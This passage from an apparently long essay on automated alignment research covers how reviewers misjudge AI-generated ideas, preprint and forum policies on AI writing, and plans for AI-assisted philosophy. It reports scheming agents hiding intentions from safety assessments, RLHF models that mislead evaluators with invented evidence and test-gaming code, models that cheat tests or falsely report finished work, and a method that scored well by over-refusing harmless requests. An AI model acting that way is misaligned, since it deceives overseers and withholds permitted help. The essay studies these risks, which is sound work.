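| 100 | 2.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With 100 trials, the good judge finds almost six times as many advances as the prejudiced one. The difference is modest with 500 trials and disappears with 1,000. More trials close the gap only if the judge just decides the order of testing. If the judge's rejections are final, the good judge never finds more than three advances, however many trials are run.

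In the August trials, an agent used about $4 of model time an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours used at most $960 to test around 160 methods, or about $6 each, not counting the graphics processor. Paying a person $150 an hour for eight hours comes to $1,200 for one untested idea. Spending $6 to test an idea is worthwhile unless its expected benefit is very small.

When trials are easy to run, an unreliable judge is also easier to tolerate, and the available judges are unreliable. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. They estimate that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

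Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measure research taste by how much computing time it saves. They define a researcher with twice the taste as one who reaches the same result with half the computing time, on a fixed problem where someone else writes the code. On eight machine-learning tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempt (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). All eight tasks were designed to give quick feedback, so they provide little evidence about the ability to choose a research programme that takes years to produce results.

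One reason not to trust the table too far is that the agents did not test every idea. In each round an agent ranked a few candidates by how plausible they seemed and trained only its top choice, so an idea it never ranked first went untested, whatever a trial cost. The August agents used the same published technique in 98% of the methods they proposed for sycophancy.

Second, a good idea can be rejected because of a bad trial. Wen and colleagues say that an evolutionary search, which keeps or drops ideas by score alone, may abandon a whole direction because one run failed for a technical reason. An agent that reads the training logs can find the fault and rerun the experiment. The choice of pass mark can also affect the verdict. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) reports that four agents tested the same claim about language models, and reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three of the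 agents had set a pass mark of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at eight and failed.

Some evidence also suggests that few good AI ideas are being overlooked. In blinded expert review for *IdeaTaste*, the AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper fared worst. But the experts rated the proposals by reading them, and the reliability of such judgments is in doubt.

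### Where there is no trusted score

If the score wrongly favours 1% of bad ideas, testing all 1,000 in the example will make about ten bad ideas look successful, alongside the ten good ones. The more trials an overseer runs, the more the outcome depends on the score, and agents that search for a high score will find its flaws faster than random testing would.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of scoring research on a single benchmark. They had one team work on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document hijack a model. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks that measure the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. An overseer who looked only at the first result would have accepted a method that didn't carry over to the other two.

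In another run, on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring method closed far more of the safety gap than the eventual winner, partly by refusing harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and had set a limit on refusals beforehand, so they threw the method out. No program can supply that foresight automatically. Somebody has to think of how a score could mislead, and there is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has thought of.

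Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) likewise calls experimental alignment research, as distinct from conceptual work, the most obvious fit for current AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the rest of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to judge such tasks. That would require a method that transfers from a task with known answers to one without them, and the only attempt so far to apply such a method to a production model produced no clear gain.

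### Alien science

A trusted score lets people use an idea they do not understand, which worries the researchers who built the system. Anthropic calls research "alien science" when people can no longer interpret or verify its ideas, even though it scores well.

So far, Wen and colleagues have found the agents' methods understandable, and have spent far less time checking them than they would have spent inventing them. They call one method alien, but only in the mild sense that people might not have thought of it, though they can follow it easily. It keeps the half of the training examples on which the teacher's labels best fit the way the strong model arranges the examples internally. But if agents are rewarded only for outcomes, Wen and colleagues expect ideas that are hard to verify, at which point science would be "merely hill-climbing". They suggest training agents to be legible, and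 the frozen papers of the August study go some way towards that.

Understanding why a method works helps researchers judge whether it will work on other models. A high PGR applies only to the models and data that produced it, whereas Lean's certificate for the Riemann proof establishes the theorem permanently. When the label-correcting method failed on Claude Sonnet 4, Wen and colleagues could suggest a cause because they knew which signal the method depended on. With an alien method, they would have had only the disappointing score. If the next system is too dangerous for trial and error, an explanation of why a method works may be the only evidence about whether it will work on that system.

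### How many winners would an expert have refused?

Wen and colleagues write that the agents succeeded in many directions that the authors had expected to fail. This is the most direct sign in either study that expert judgement would have discarded good ideas. However, they give no count of these successes, published no forecasts made before the experiments, and don't say how many of the directions they expected to fail did fail. If only three of 50 such directions worked, for example, the experts' pessimism was mostly sound.

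The August study asked 28 experienced researchers to propose ideas but not to judge the agents' proposals. The winning methods were probably not very strange. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both centered on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as without it, and an expert would have been unlikely to refuse to try that.

Kanke comes closest to the missing measurement, because that study ran even the ideas that their proposers liked least. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed small follow-up experiments and ranked them. Other agents attempted all 415, and a panel of three models judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The proposers' first choices matched the panel's favourite more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the experiment each proposer had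 written down first. Models did both the ranking and the final judging, so the result is not evidence about human experts.

The frozen papers would make it fairly easy to count how often researchers would reject good ideas. Researchers could read a sample of the 1,601 papers without seeing the scores, mark the ideas they would refuse to try, and compare their refusals with the results. But the count would cover only ideas that an agent had already ranked above its others.

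## Persuasive but unsound AI research

Overseers who try out more strange ideas will also encounter more wrong ones, and some of those will be very convincing. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that convincing mistakes could ruin automated alignment research even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan that several researchers have proposed in some form. In this plan, today's AI agents help people do alignment research on the next generation of agents. The results go into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next agent is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developers deploy the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. People hand over more of the research at each step. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming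 and ask whether the assessments would be right.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result, for example about what a paper's findings imply.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though few could write down exactly what makes it show one. Bowkis and colleagues also count writing as easy to supervise, so people's ratings can teach a model to write. But when a fuzzy task is hard to supervise, a model that learns from people's ratings also learns the flaws in their judgement.

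Researchers working to make AI more capable can usually train a model, run a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely deploy a system to see whether it does harm, so they measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models. They then have to judge how well the results apply to the real system, and combine many such results into one estimate. Bowkis and colleagues consider both tasks hard to supervise, and in a footnote they add a third, deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing. An overseer who discards an idea makes that decision, so on their account people's judgement is flawed there too.

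### Why the errors may be harder to catch

Human research also contains errors that reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect worse from AI research.

Developers train models on human approval. Reviewers mark down the mistakes they notice, so the mistakes that survive training are mostly ones they don't notice. People trying to publish papers are under some of the same pressure, but peer review doesn't directly alter their brains the way training alters a model.

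Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make and a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. That is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test could reveal its purpose in ways that no reviewer would check.

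AI research is also more correlated. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share blind spots, and the agents in Anthropic's August study did keep returning to one technique for sycophancy. Suppose, for illustration, that developers think there is a 20% chance that a new agent is scheming. Ten papers each report a test that a harmless agent always passes and a schemer passes half the time, and the agent passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a schemer had one chance in 1,024 of passing them all, and the probability that the agent is scheming falls to about one in 4,000. If instead all ten tests rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and a schemer would pass every time, the probability falls only to about one in 40. Ninety more papers based on the same theory would barely change it.

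Agents can also produce research far faster than people can read it. Reviewers will feel pressure to hurry, and a large body of evidence has more hidden connections for them to miss. They could ask an agent to pick out the most important papers, but then they would be trusting the agent's judgement of what is important.

Finally, a solution for a system much more capable than people may depend on arguments that people can't follow, because the solution uses unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb that a model has learned from vast amounts of data. Reviewers would then have no way to find any errors.

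### Why trial and error may not correct a safety assessment

Science has recovered from many bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it. Physicists gave it up after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields such as psychology.

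They think it could fail entirely for a safety assessment, because deployment is what tests the assessment. If the developers deploy a scheming agent, it may cause a catastrophe before anyone finds the mistake. The scheming agent would also be helping to write the next assessment, so the plan would have lost what it depended on.

Much of alignment research does not face this problem yet. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models frequently state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. Trial and error would keep working on more capable systems if their first failures were small and visible. That is possible, but counting on it would be reckless because a scheming model by definition hides its intentions.

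### What training on approval did to reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about approval. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers usually have a second model predict the ratings, because collecting enough from people is too expensive.

The team used two small models, each with about seven billion parameters. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

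| | Reading, rewards based on judgements of similar answers | Reading, rewards based on general chatbot ratings | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Rise in wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. An evaluator guessing at random between two answers would be wrong half the time, so the evaluators in the first column ended up doing worse than chance.

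Evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. In the reading task, the trained model cherry-picked or invented evidence and made arguments with subtle fallacies. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests per program. Its programs passed the evaluators' tests but were partly wrong and harder to read. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did no better than chance.

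These models are small and old by now, and the evaluators had minutes, whereas a reviewer of a safety assessment might have weeks. The experiment shows that ordinary training on human approval can make people worse at judging a model's output, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for experts with more time.

Bowkis and colleagues cite more recent figures from Anthropic, which found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and from OpenAI, which found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing such a task 29% of the time. Much more capable models still misreport their work, but neither figure shows how often a reviewer would have believed them. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch.

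If approval training does make unsound work more convincing, it can make a review useless even if the judge is as careful as before. The judge in the first example passed 30% of the real advances and 10% of everything else, so 2.9% of the passed outputs were advances. If training raises the pass rate for everything else to 30% as well, the judge passes 300 outputs, of which three are advances, or 1%, the same share as among the unreviewed outputs.

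### Counting persuasive ideas

Some alignment researchers think more careful review wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose that, among all documents of a certain length, 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2^100 of those are correct. A system that picks a promising proposal at random has about a one in 10^30 chance of finding a correct one. Even if years of expert study cut the promising proposals to 2^150 and kept every correct one, the chance would be about one in 10^15. On this view, selecting more strictly for proposals that look promising can't find correct ones, so something else has to push the system towards the truth.

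The exact numbers are invented, but the reasoning is that any further complicated requirement, such as being true, rules out nearly all the candidates that met the earlier ones. Critics reply that the same reasoning applies to proposals by people, however clever, and people's convincing proposals are not all worthless. People follow evidence and try to be right instead of picking at random from everything that would convince a reviewer, which leads them to a small region where true ideas are much more common.

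This reply seems to defeat the calculation, but a weaker version of the worry remains. A model isn't picking at random either, and if it has learned to be correct on tasks with known answers, some of that may carry over. Training on approval then pushes it towards whatever convinces reviewers, true or not. Experiments are needed to measure how strong that push is compared with the pressure towards truth.

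The two sides also disagree about how much easier it is to recognise a good idea than to produce one. Recognising a good cipher seems clearly easier than inventing one, but much of the work in cryptography went into learning which attacks a cipher has to withstand, and cryptographers still can't prove that AES, the standard cipher, is secure. If reviewers can't recognise good alignment proposals, human research has a problem too, because nobody could be confident that the best human proposals were worth adopting.

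A model can make up for false rejections by writing more proposals if the judge's rejections are a matter of luck. Even if a judge passes only one sound proposal in 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 sound proposals passes, so the judge is still useful if hardly any unsound ones get through. But a judge who lacks the concepts to appreciate an idea will reject the hundredth version for the same reason as the first. Writing more proposals therefore doesn't help with premature dismissal, and it gives unsound proposals more chances to pass.

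### A solution that nobody accepts

Bowkis and colleagues set aside two other ways the plan could fail. One is sabotage by a scheming agent. The other is that the agents and human researchers find no solution, in which case, they write, "we fail to align Agent N+1 but are aware of our failure."

But an agent might find a sound solution that the reviewers then reject. The developers would again know that they had no accepted solution, but they would be wrong about why. They couldn't tell from the result whether the agent had failed to find a sound solution or the reviewers had rejected one.

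Suppose there was a 20% chance that the agents' work contained a sound solution, and the reviewers reject sound solutions 70% of the time. If they reject everything, there is still about a 15% chance that a sound solution is among the rejects, assuming they were equally likely to reject all the unsound proposals whether or not there was a sound one. If they reject sound solutions 95% of the time, the chance is about 19%, so rejecting everything is almost no evidence that the work contained no sound solution.

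There is still a good reason to set this case aside. If the developers refuse to deploy an agent without an accepted solution, the outcome is safe whether a solution is rejected or never found. Wrongly accepting one could lead to catastrophe, which is why the threshold for acceptance should be so high.

This defence covers the decision to deploy, but not what the developers do next. If they believe the agents found nothing, they may give up on an approach that had worked. They may also be under pressure to go ahead with whichever remaining proposal looks best. If they have already rejected the only sound proposal, the one they choose will be unsound, so a false rejection can lead to a false acceptance.

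Bowkis and colleagues' own premises suggest that sound research could be rejected fairly often. They cite the refusal of whole fields to adopt well-supported ideas as evidence that people judge research badly. They also expect agents' assessments to drift towards unfamiliar concepts, and some arguments to be beyond human understanding. Reviewers can't see the errors or the merits of an argument they don't understand, so careful reviewers who have read the paper's warnings will probably reject it. The more seriously they take those warnings, the more sound but unfamiliar work they will reject.

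The paper considers two main remedies. One trains agents on tasks that people can supervise and relies on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. The other, scalable oversight, splits a hard judgement into parts that people can judge more easily. Bowkis and colleagues find serious problems with each remedy, but if either one worked, it should reduce both kinds of error.

One of their smaller proposals could make false rejections worse. An agent would condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and developers would score these by how well another agent could use them to predict the original research's conclusions. Reviewers would have much less to read, but the agent would have little reason to include an odd idea mostly unrelated to the other conclusions, because it would add little to the score.

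### Two papers a month

Research outlets already receive more AI-assisted work than their staff can read, and some now limit what people may submit, regardless of quality. The largest example is arXiv, a server for preprints (papers that have usually not yet been peer reviewed), where volunteer moderators check each submission before it appears.

In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that from 1 October 2026 each submitter could send in only two papers a month. The server's monthly submissions had roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then roughly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, so moderators only had to restrain the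 few who went far beyond it. The new rule is a "stopgap" while the staff improve their tools and work out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's editorial advisory council, says that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, which can delay other people's good papers by days or weeks (Gault, 2026). A limit would therefore protect sound work too. The moderators are also seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more cases of authors splitting one study into several articles.

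Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. October is a day longer than September, though, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of about 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month of data isn't enough to tell.

Avasthi (2026) argues that the submission limit mostly misses the authors who cause the trouble. It counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so a paper mill can rotate submitters, while a student with several thesis chapters has to wait. Rejected papers also count towards the limit, which gives authors a reason to censor themselves.

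Suppose an author has two places and three papers, two ordinary and one strange. An ordinary paper has a 95% chance of getting past the moderators, and the strange one has a 60% chance. Before the cap, the author could send all three and lose little if the moderators declined the strange one. Now sending the strange paper means leaving out an ordinary one, so the author has to value it about 1.6 times as much to send it. Many authors will hold the strange paper back, and the moderators will never see it. The cap leaves authors to screen their own papers by guessing what the moderators will find plausible.

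Avasthi would prefer automated checks, with faster handling for submissions that link their claims to data, code and records of how the work was done. This is sensible for experiments, since honest researchers can easily attach these materials and they are hard to fake in bulk. But a conceptual argument has no data to link to, so it would be handled slowly, along with the fake submissions.

An earlier rule affects conceptual work more directly. Singh (2025) notes that since 31 October 2025 arXiv's computer science section has posted position papers (which argue for a view) and review articles only with proof that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. According to the news site The Decoder, arXiv never officially accepted these types of paper, though moderators used to let some through, and ordinary research papers are unaffected. The rule could spread to other fields that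 face similar waves of submissions. If moderators class a new argument about AI safety as a position paper, it now needs reviewers' approval before it can appear on arXiv. That approval is a judgement of plausibility, which preprint servers had not required.

Singh is concerned that a well-presented paper is no longer a sign of serious work, as it used to be. Moderators who can't rely on presentation must either read more closely, which takes time they don't have, or use some other sign, such as who the author is. In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Before that, an academic email address was enough. Since May it has also threatened one-year bans for people who submit AI slop.

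### Rules about topics and wording

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further and temporarily stopped taking new submissions about AI in November 2025, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). For about three months it turned away papers that tested or proposed AI models or theorized about the future of AI, with case-by-case exceptions for empirical research on AI in society. The aim was to ease the pressure on moderators, encourage authors to go elsewhere and gain time to write a policy. The pause was short and public, and authors could post their papers on other servers, so it probably did little lasting harm. But it applied to theories about the future of AI regardless of their quality.

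LessWrong, a forum that hosts a good deal of conceptual alignment research, has rules for AI-written posts. An early version, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, requires such posts to be not just true but "reliably true, with low cost to moderator attention". The moderators thought that models' writing was nowhere near that standard.

The forum's 2026 announcement, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, describes a policy that lets authors include AI-written text in labelled blocks. Outside those blocks, software rejects any post that scores above a threshold on an AI-text detector, even from established users, and the moderators were lowering the threshold. Their main reason for the policy is that readers treat a post as the author's testimony. Authors should be able to explain why they are so confident of a claim, but people who post a model's sentences often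 find that they don't believe what they posted.

The rule lets an author use facts and arguments that a model helped develop, provided that the author writes them up. This is a much better filter than banning a topic, because at least one person must have understood the idea and be willing to defend it.

Users still objected. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, feared having to label several popular posts that a model had helped to write, and expected readers to take the label as a sign of slop. Moderators replied that those posts were fine and that the detector had scored each of them zero. Another user complained that people who do good automated alignment research now also have to persuade others to read it despite the label, which takes a different skill.

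A moderator answered that the rejected posts showed how bad the forum would become with unlabelled AI writing, and that a human expert could verify a real result and write it up, or vouch for it. This is a fair answer for an experiment or a proof. But if an argument uses concepts that no expert has learned yet, nobody can verify it or honestly vouch for it. The author can only put it in a labelled block, which readers may skip.

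## Judging AI philosophy and conceptual alignment work

Developers who want AI systems to do conceptual alignment research have to decide which conclusions to use, so they can't just leave an argument that nobody understands in a labelled block, as a forum can. In April 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, proposed that developers start with the research people can already check and use it to build better judges for the research they can't yet check.

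### Checkable research first

Carlsmith aims for an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks such a system would be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and that it could work fast enough to keep up with AI systems that improve AI capabilities.

Carlsmith groups research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary science involves vaguer questions, such as what a result means, but experiments and mathematics settle many of them. Conceptual research has no such number, and experiments and mathematics don't settle its questions in the same way. He considers humanity's record of evaluating ordinary science fairly strong and its record in philosophy and futurism weak, because disagreements in those fields are widespread and last a long time.

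Much alignment research is experimental, so he would automate that part first. The automated researchers would then run many experiments on evaluation. They would test ways of splitting a hard judgement into easier ones, study how training on tasks people can mark affects a model's behaviour on tasks they can't, and develop tools for reading models' internal workings. Developers would use the improved methods to train and check AI systems that do conceptual work.

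An idea that judges can't yet appreciate can wait for better judges if developers need it only late in the plan and somebody has kept it. But if developers need it to build the automated researchers, people have to recognise it without those researchers' help. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the early stage needs no major conceptual advance of this kind, though he expects the full path to a safe superintelligence to need some. One commenter on his essay disagreed and thought the point might be crucial.

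The plan to study generalisation also has a weakness. If experts can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, developers can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. A good result is some evidence that the model will cope with level 3. Another commenter pointed out that in alignment research this test may not distinguish a model that has learned what is good from one that has learned what looks good to people. This is because conceptual research is marked by experts' opinions rather than against right answers, as in physics.

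For example, a test set might contain 100 proposals, 10 of them sound. The experts recognise seven of the sound ones but lack the concepts to appreciate the other three. One model endorses all 10 sound proposals and no others, while an imitator endorses only the seven the experts recognised. Scored against the experts' verdicts, the better model gets 97% and the imitator gets 100%. The developers would keep the imitator, which repeats the experts' three premature dismissals. Carlsmith also suggests studying these methods in fields with known answers and hoping that the lessons carry over. That would avoid this problem, but nobody could easily check whether the lessons had carried over.

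### Judging the work or its source

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can check the text or find out who wrote it and how. People usually do some of both. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper also knows that the colleague was probably trying to get things right, which is harder to know about a model.

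Evidence about an idea's source matters most when a judge can't assess the content, because it may be the only thing that can count in the idea's favour. It can also count against the idea. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) reports the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that journals should reject AI-written submissions. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time, and he thinks a text is more likely to deserve some of it if an expert wrote it than if a model produced the same words.

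Suppose a difficult paper takes 10 hours to understand, and finding an important new argument is worth 200 hours of reading. The paper is then worth reading if it has more than a 5% chance of containing one. A reader who puts the chance at 8% for an expert's paper and 2% for a model's will read the expert's and skip the model's. Skipping it is reasonable given those estimates, but the reader then won't find out whether 2% was too low.

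One commenter said that before AI, they had assumed a hard passage by a human author would make sense in the end and so be worth the effort. They had no such confidence in a hard passage by Claude. This distrust matters little for clear writing on familiar subjects, but it does the most harm to arguments that depend on a new concept, because they are usually hard to follow at first.

Other commenters objected to the proposed ban. Dale Miller argued that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. This seems right, and it means Schwitzgebel's argument is a better reason to skip unpublished AI papers than to stop journals from considering them. Eli Alshanetsky pointed out that there is no public method for verifying who wrote a text, so a ban would depend on authors' pledges and editors' hunches.

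Matthew Braham asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would stop being worth reading if an AI had found it, and compared this with a convincing AI answer to the hard problem of consciousness (why physical processes in the brain feel like anything). Four months later, Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude, and mathematicians took it seriously because the proof checker Lean had accepted it. No program can certify an answer to the hard problem, so such an answer could only be convincing.

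Some philosophers propose that journals publish excellent AI papers if a human sponsors each one. This should limit the number of submissions, but it doesn't help with premature dismissal, because a person has to recognize a paper's worth before sponsoring it.

### Conceptual thinking in ordinary science

One objection to Carlsmith's plan is that it separates empirical work from conceptual work, which scientists can't do. A commenter looked up how long neurons take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. The shorter figure seems to come from measuring how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two neurons and assuming that it leaves by reabsorption. The commenter thinks that most of it drifts away instead. A scientist who only repeated the experiments would get both numbers every time and might conclude that biology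 is messy. Explaining the discrepancy takes conceptual work, because someone has to consider that one experiment may not measure what it was believed to measure.

Carlsmith replied that such a thought doesn't make the research conceptual in his sense, because once somebody suggests that the chemical drifts away, an experiment can probably test it.

The commenter then raised a problem that this reply doesn't solve. When an AI reviewer reports that a paper lacks a key idea and supplies the idea, a person can usually check, but nobody can check a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that the same is true whenever people ask an AI for suggestions, such as a more efficient neural network design, so it is no special difficulty for alignment unless the AI is deliberately holding back. He is right that the problem is general, but a company that misses a better network design only loses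 some efficiency, while a safety argument that misses a key consideration may be wrong. A rejection has the same weakness as a report that nothing is missing, because the judge is in effect reporting that an idea contains nothing of value, and a person can't confirm that by looking at the idea again.

Another commenter wanted to drop Carlsmith's categories and rank research by how easy it is to verify. The commenter argued that only some scientists can work out what is going on from hints and indirect evidence, and that they then collect more direct evidence until the rest have to concede, as happened with plate tectonics. In the commenter's view, philosophers have no such evidence to collect, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them rise in the profession and hire others like themselves. Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but wanted to explain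 where it comes from, and thinks experiments and formal methods are among the main sources.

The two positions are close, and the commenter's account also explains why false rejections last longer in philosophy. Geneticists who had dismissed Avery's work on DNA changed their minds within months of a new experiment. But a few philosophers who correctly recognize a good idea may have no way to convince the others, and may remain a minority indefinitely.

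Carlsmith takes some comfort from commercial incentives, since companies need to evaluate AI work in many fields. A commenter doubted that this would produce good judges of ideas. An investor could give an AI $100,000, promise it a reward once it had made $1 billion, and wait a year for lawyers and accountants to look for wrongdoing, all without having to assess any arguments.

In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith suggests that philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual work. A judge of long-range forecasts can practise on older or shorter-range ones, and a judge of safety arguments can practise on systems that would do little harm if they failed. Philosophers never get results like these to check their judgments against, even after a delay.

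### Progress that nobody can define

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, worries that nobody can say how philosophers recognise progress. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* describes how Dai reached this question. Puzzles about probability, such as how to reason about being copied, led to decision theory and then to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it finds answers. Dai found almost nobody else working on it, even though people may soon rely on AI for philosophical answers. One acquaintance in AI safety had an unpublished idea but was too busy to discuss it, and another thought the problem important but was better suited to different work.

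Elsewhere Dai has compared philosophy with mathematics before the invention of logic, when someone might have claimed that a proof's quality was only its power to convince people. Logic later supplied a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology, and the proof assistant Lean applies it line by line. Dai doesn't know whether philosophy has a similar, undiscovered standard, but can't rule it out. Without one, nobody can estimate how often philosophers reject good arguments, because there is nothing to check their verdicts against.

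A critic replied that people make progress by getting feedback from reality, and that long chains of abstract reasoning without it usually end in confusion. The critic thought that starting a company would clear up more philosophical confusion than thinking hard in isolation, and that there may be no correct metaphilosophy to find. When Dai asked which philosophical questions a company could clarify, the critic named practical decision-making and one's own values. Starting a company could plausibly help with practical questions, but it is hard to see how it would teach anyone to reason about being copied.

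Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, applies a similar worry to problems instead of solutions. A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can understand, so they are unlikely to deploy an AI system while it remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may well deploy the system anyway. Dai concludes that solving legible problems can do harm, because it brings deployment forward while illegible problems remain unsolved. He also concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

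To accept an AI's solution to an illegible problem, an overseer has to see both that the problem is real and that the solution works. If the overseer has a 30% chance of seeing the problem, and then a 30% chance of seeing that the solution works, a sound solution has only a 9% chance of being accepted. An overseer who doesn't see the problem will probably find the solution pointless, however clearly the AI explains it.

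One commenter doubted that leaders would stop even for an obvious problem. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. The same commenter suggested that a problem's legibility may be a fairly good guide to its importance, so researchers may have good reason to neglect many of the obscure problems. That may be true on average, but a problem that is probably unimportant can still deserve a few days of somebody's time, just as an improbable idea can be worth testing.

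Dai (2025), in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, hopes that AI advisers might one day understand illegible problems even if the people in charge don't. Those advisers would need to be good at philosophy, and Dai considers AI's philosophical competence a largely illegible problem too.

### A ladder of graders

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog is the blogging name of Matthew Adelstein, then a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. His follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), describes how such systems might become good enough at philosophy. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't guarantee that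 any particular method would work.

One method is to train AI models in stages. Human philosophers design tests and grade models on their philosophical skill, and developers adjust the models to earn better grades. The resulting models should be somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers. They then grade the next generation, which grades the one after, and so on. This works if graders at every stage can recognise philosophy better than their own.

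Suppose a model in the first generation produces a sound argument that depends on a concept no philosopher has. The graders find its central term obscure. They also think the argument ignores an obvious objection, because they can't see how the concept answers it. They give the model a lower score, and the developers make the next generation more like the competing models.

If the new generation of models is better at philosophy, it may understand the concept and reward any model that still uses it. If it has learned the human graders' habits, it will also mark the concept down, and the approach will become rarer with each generation, as unfamiliar approaches do when models are trained on graders' verdicts. So the argument can gain acceptance only if some models keep producing it until the graders are able to understand it.

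The ladder's height depends on how far above their own level graders can recognise good work. Suppose human graders have a skill of 100 on an invented scale and can recognise work up to 110, so the next generation reaches 110. If this margin stays at 10 points, the third set of graders will be at 120 and will recognise an argument that requires 125. If the margin halves each time, the generations reach 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, but never pass 120, so that argument stays out of reach. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that graders might eventually lose their advantage, but would find it a bit surprising if this happened abruptly. A gradual narrowing can also stop the ladder.

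If the tenth generation endorses the argument, people have to decide whether the graders now understand more than they do or have become mistaken, and they still lack the concept that would help them tell. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AI systems and trusting them where they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if all of them learned from the same human graders, because a shared prejudice would also produce it. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought's podcast, doubted that recursive grading works as well as it needs to. They also discussed how selecting against conclusions that seem weird to people could lock in something mediocre.

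### Recognising skill and recognising truth

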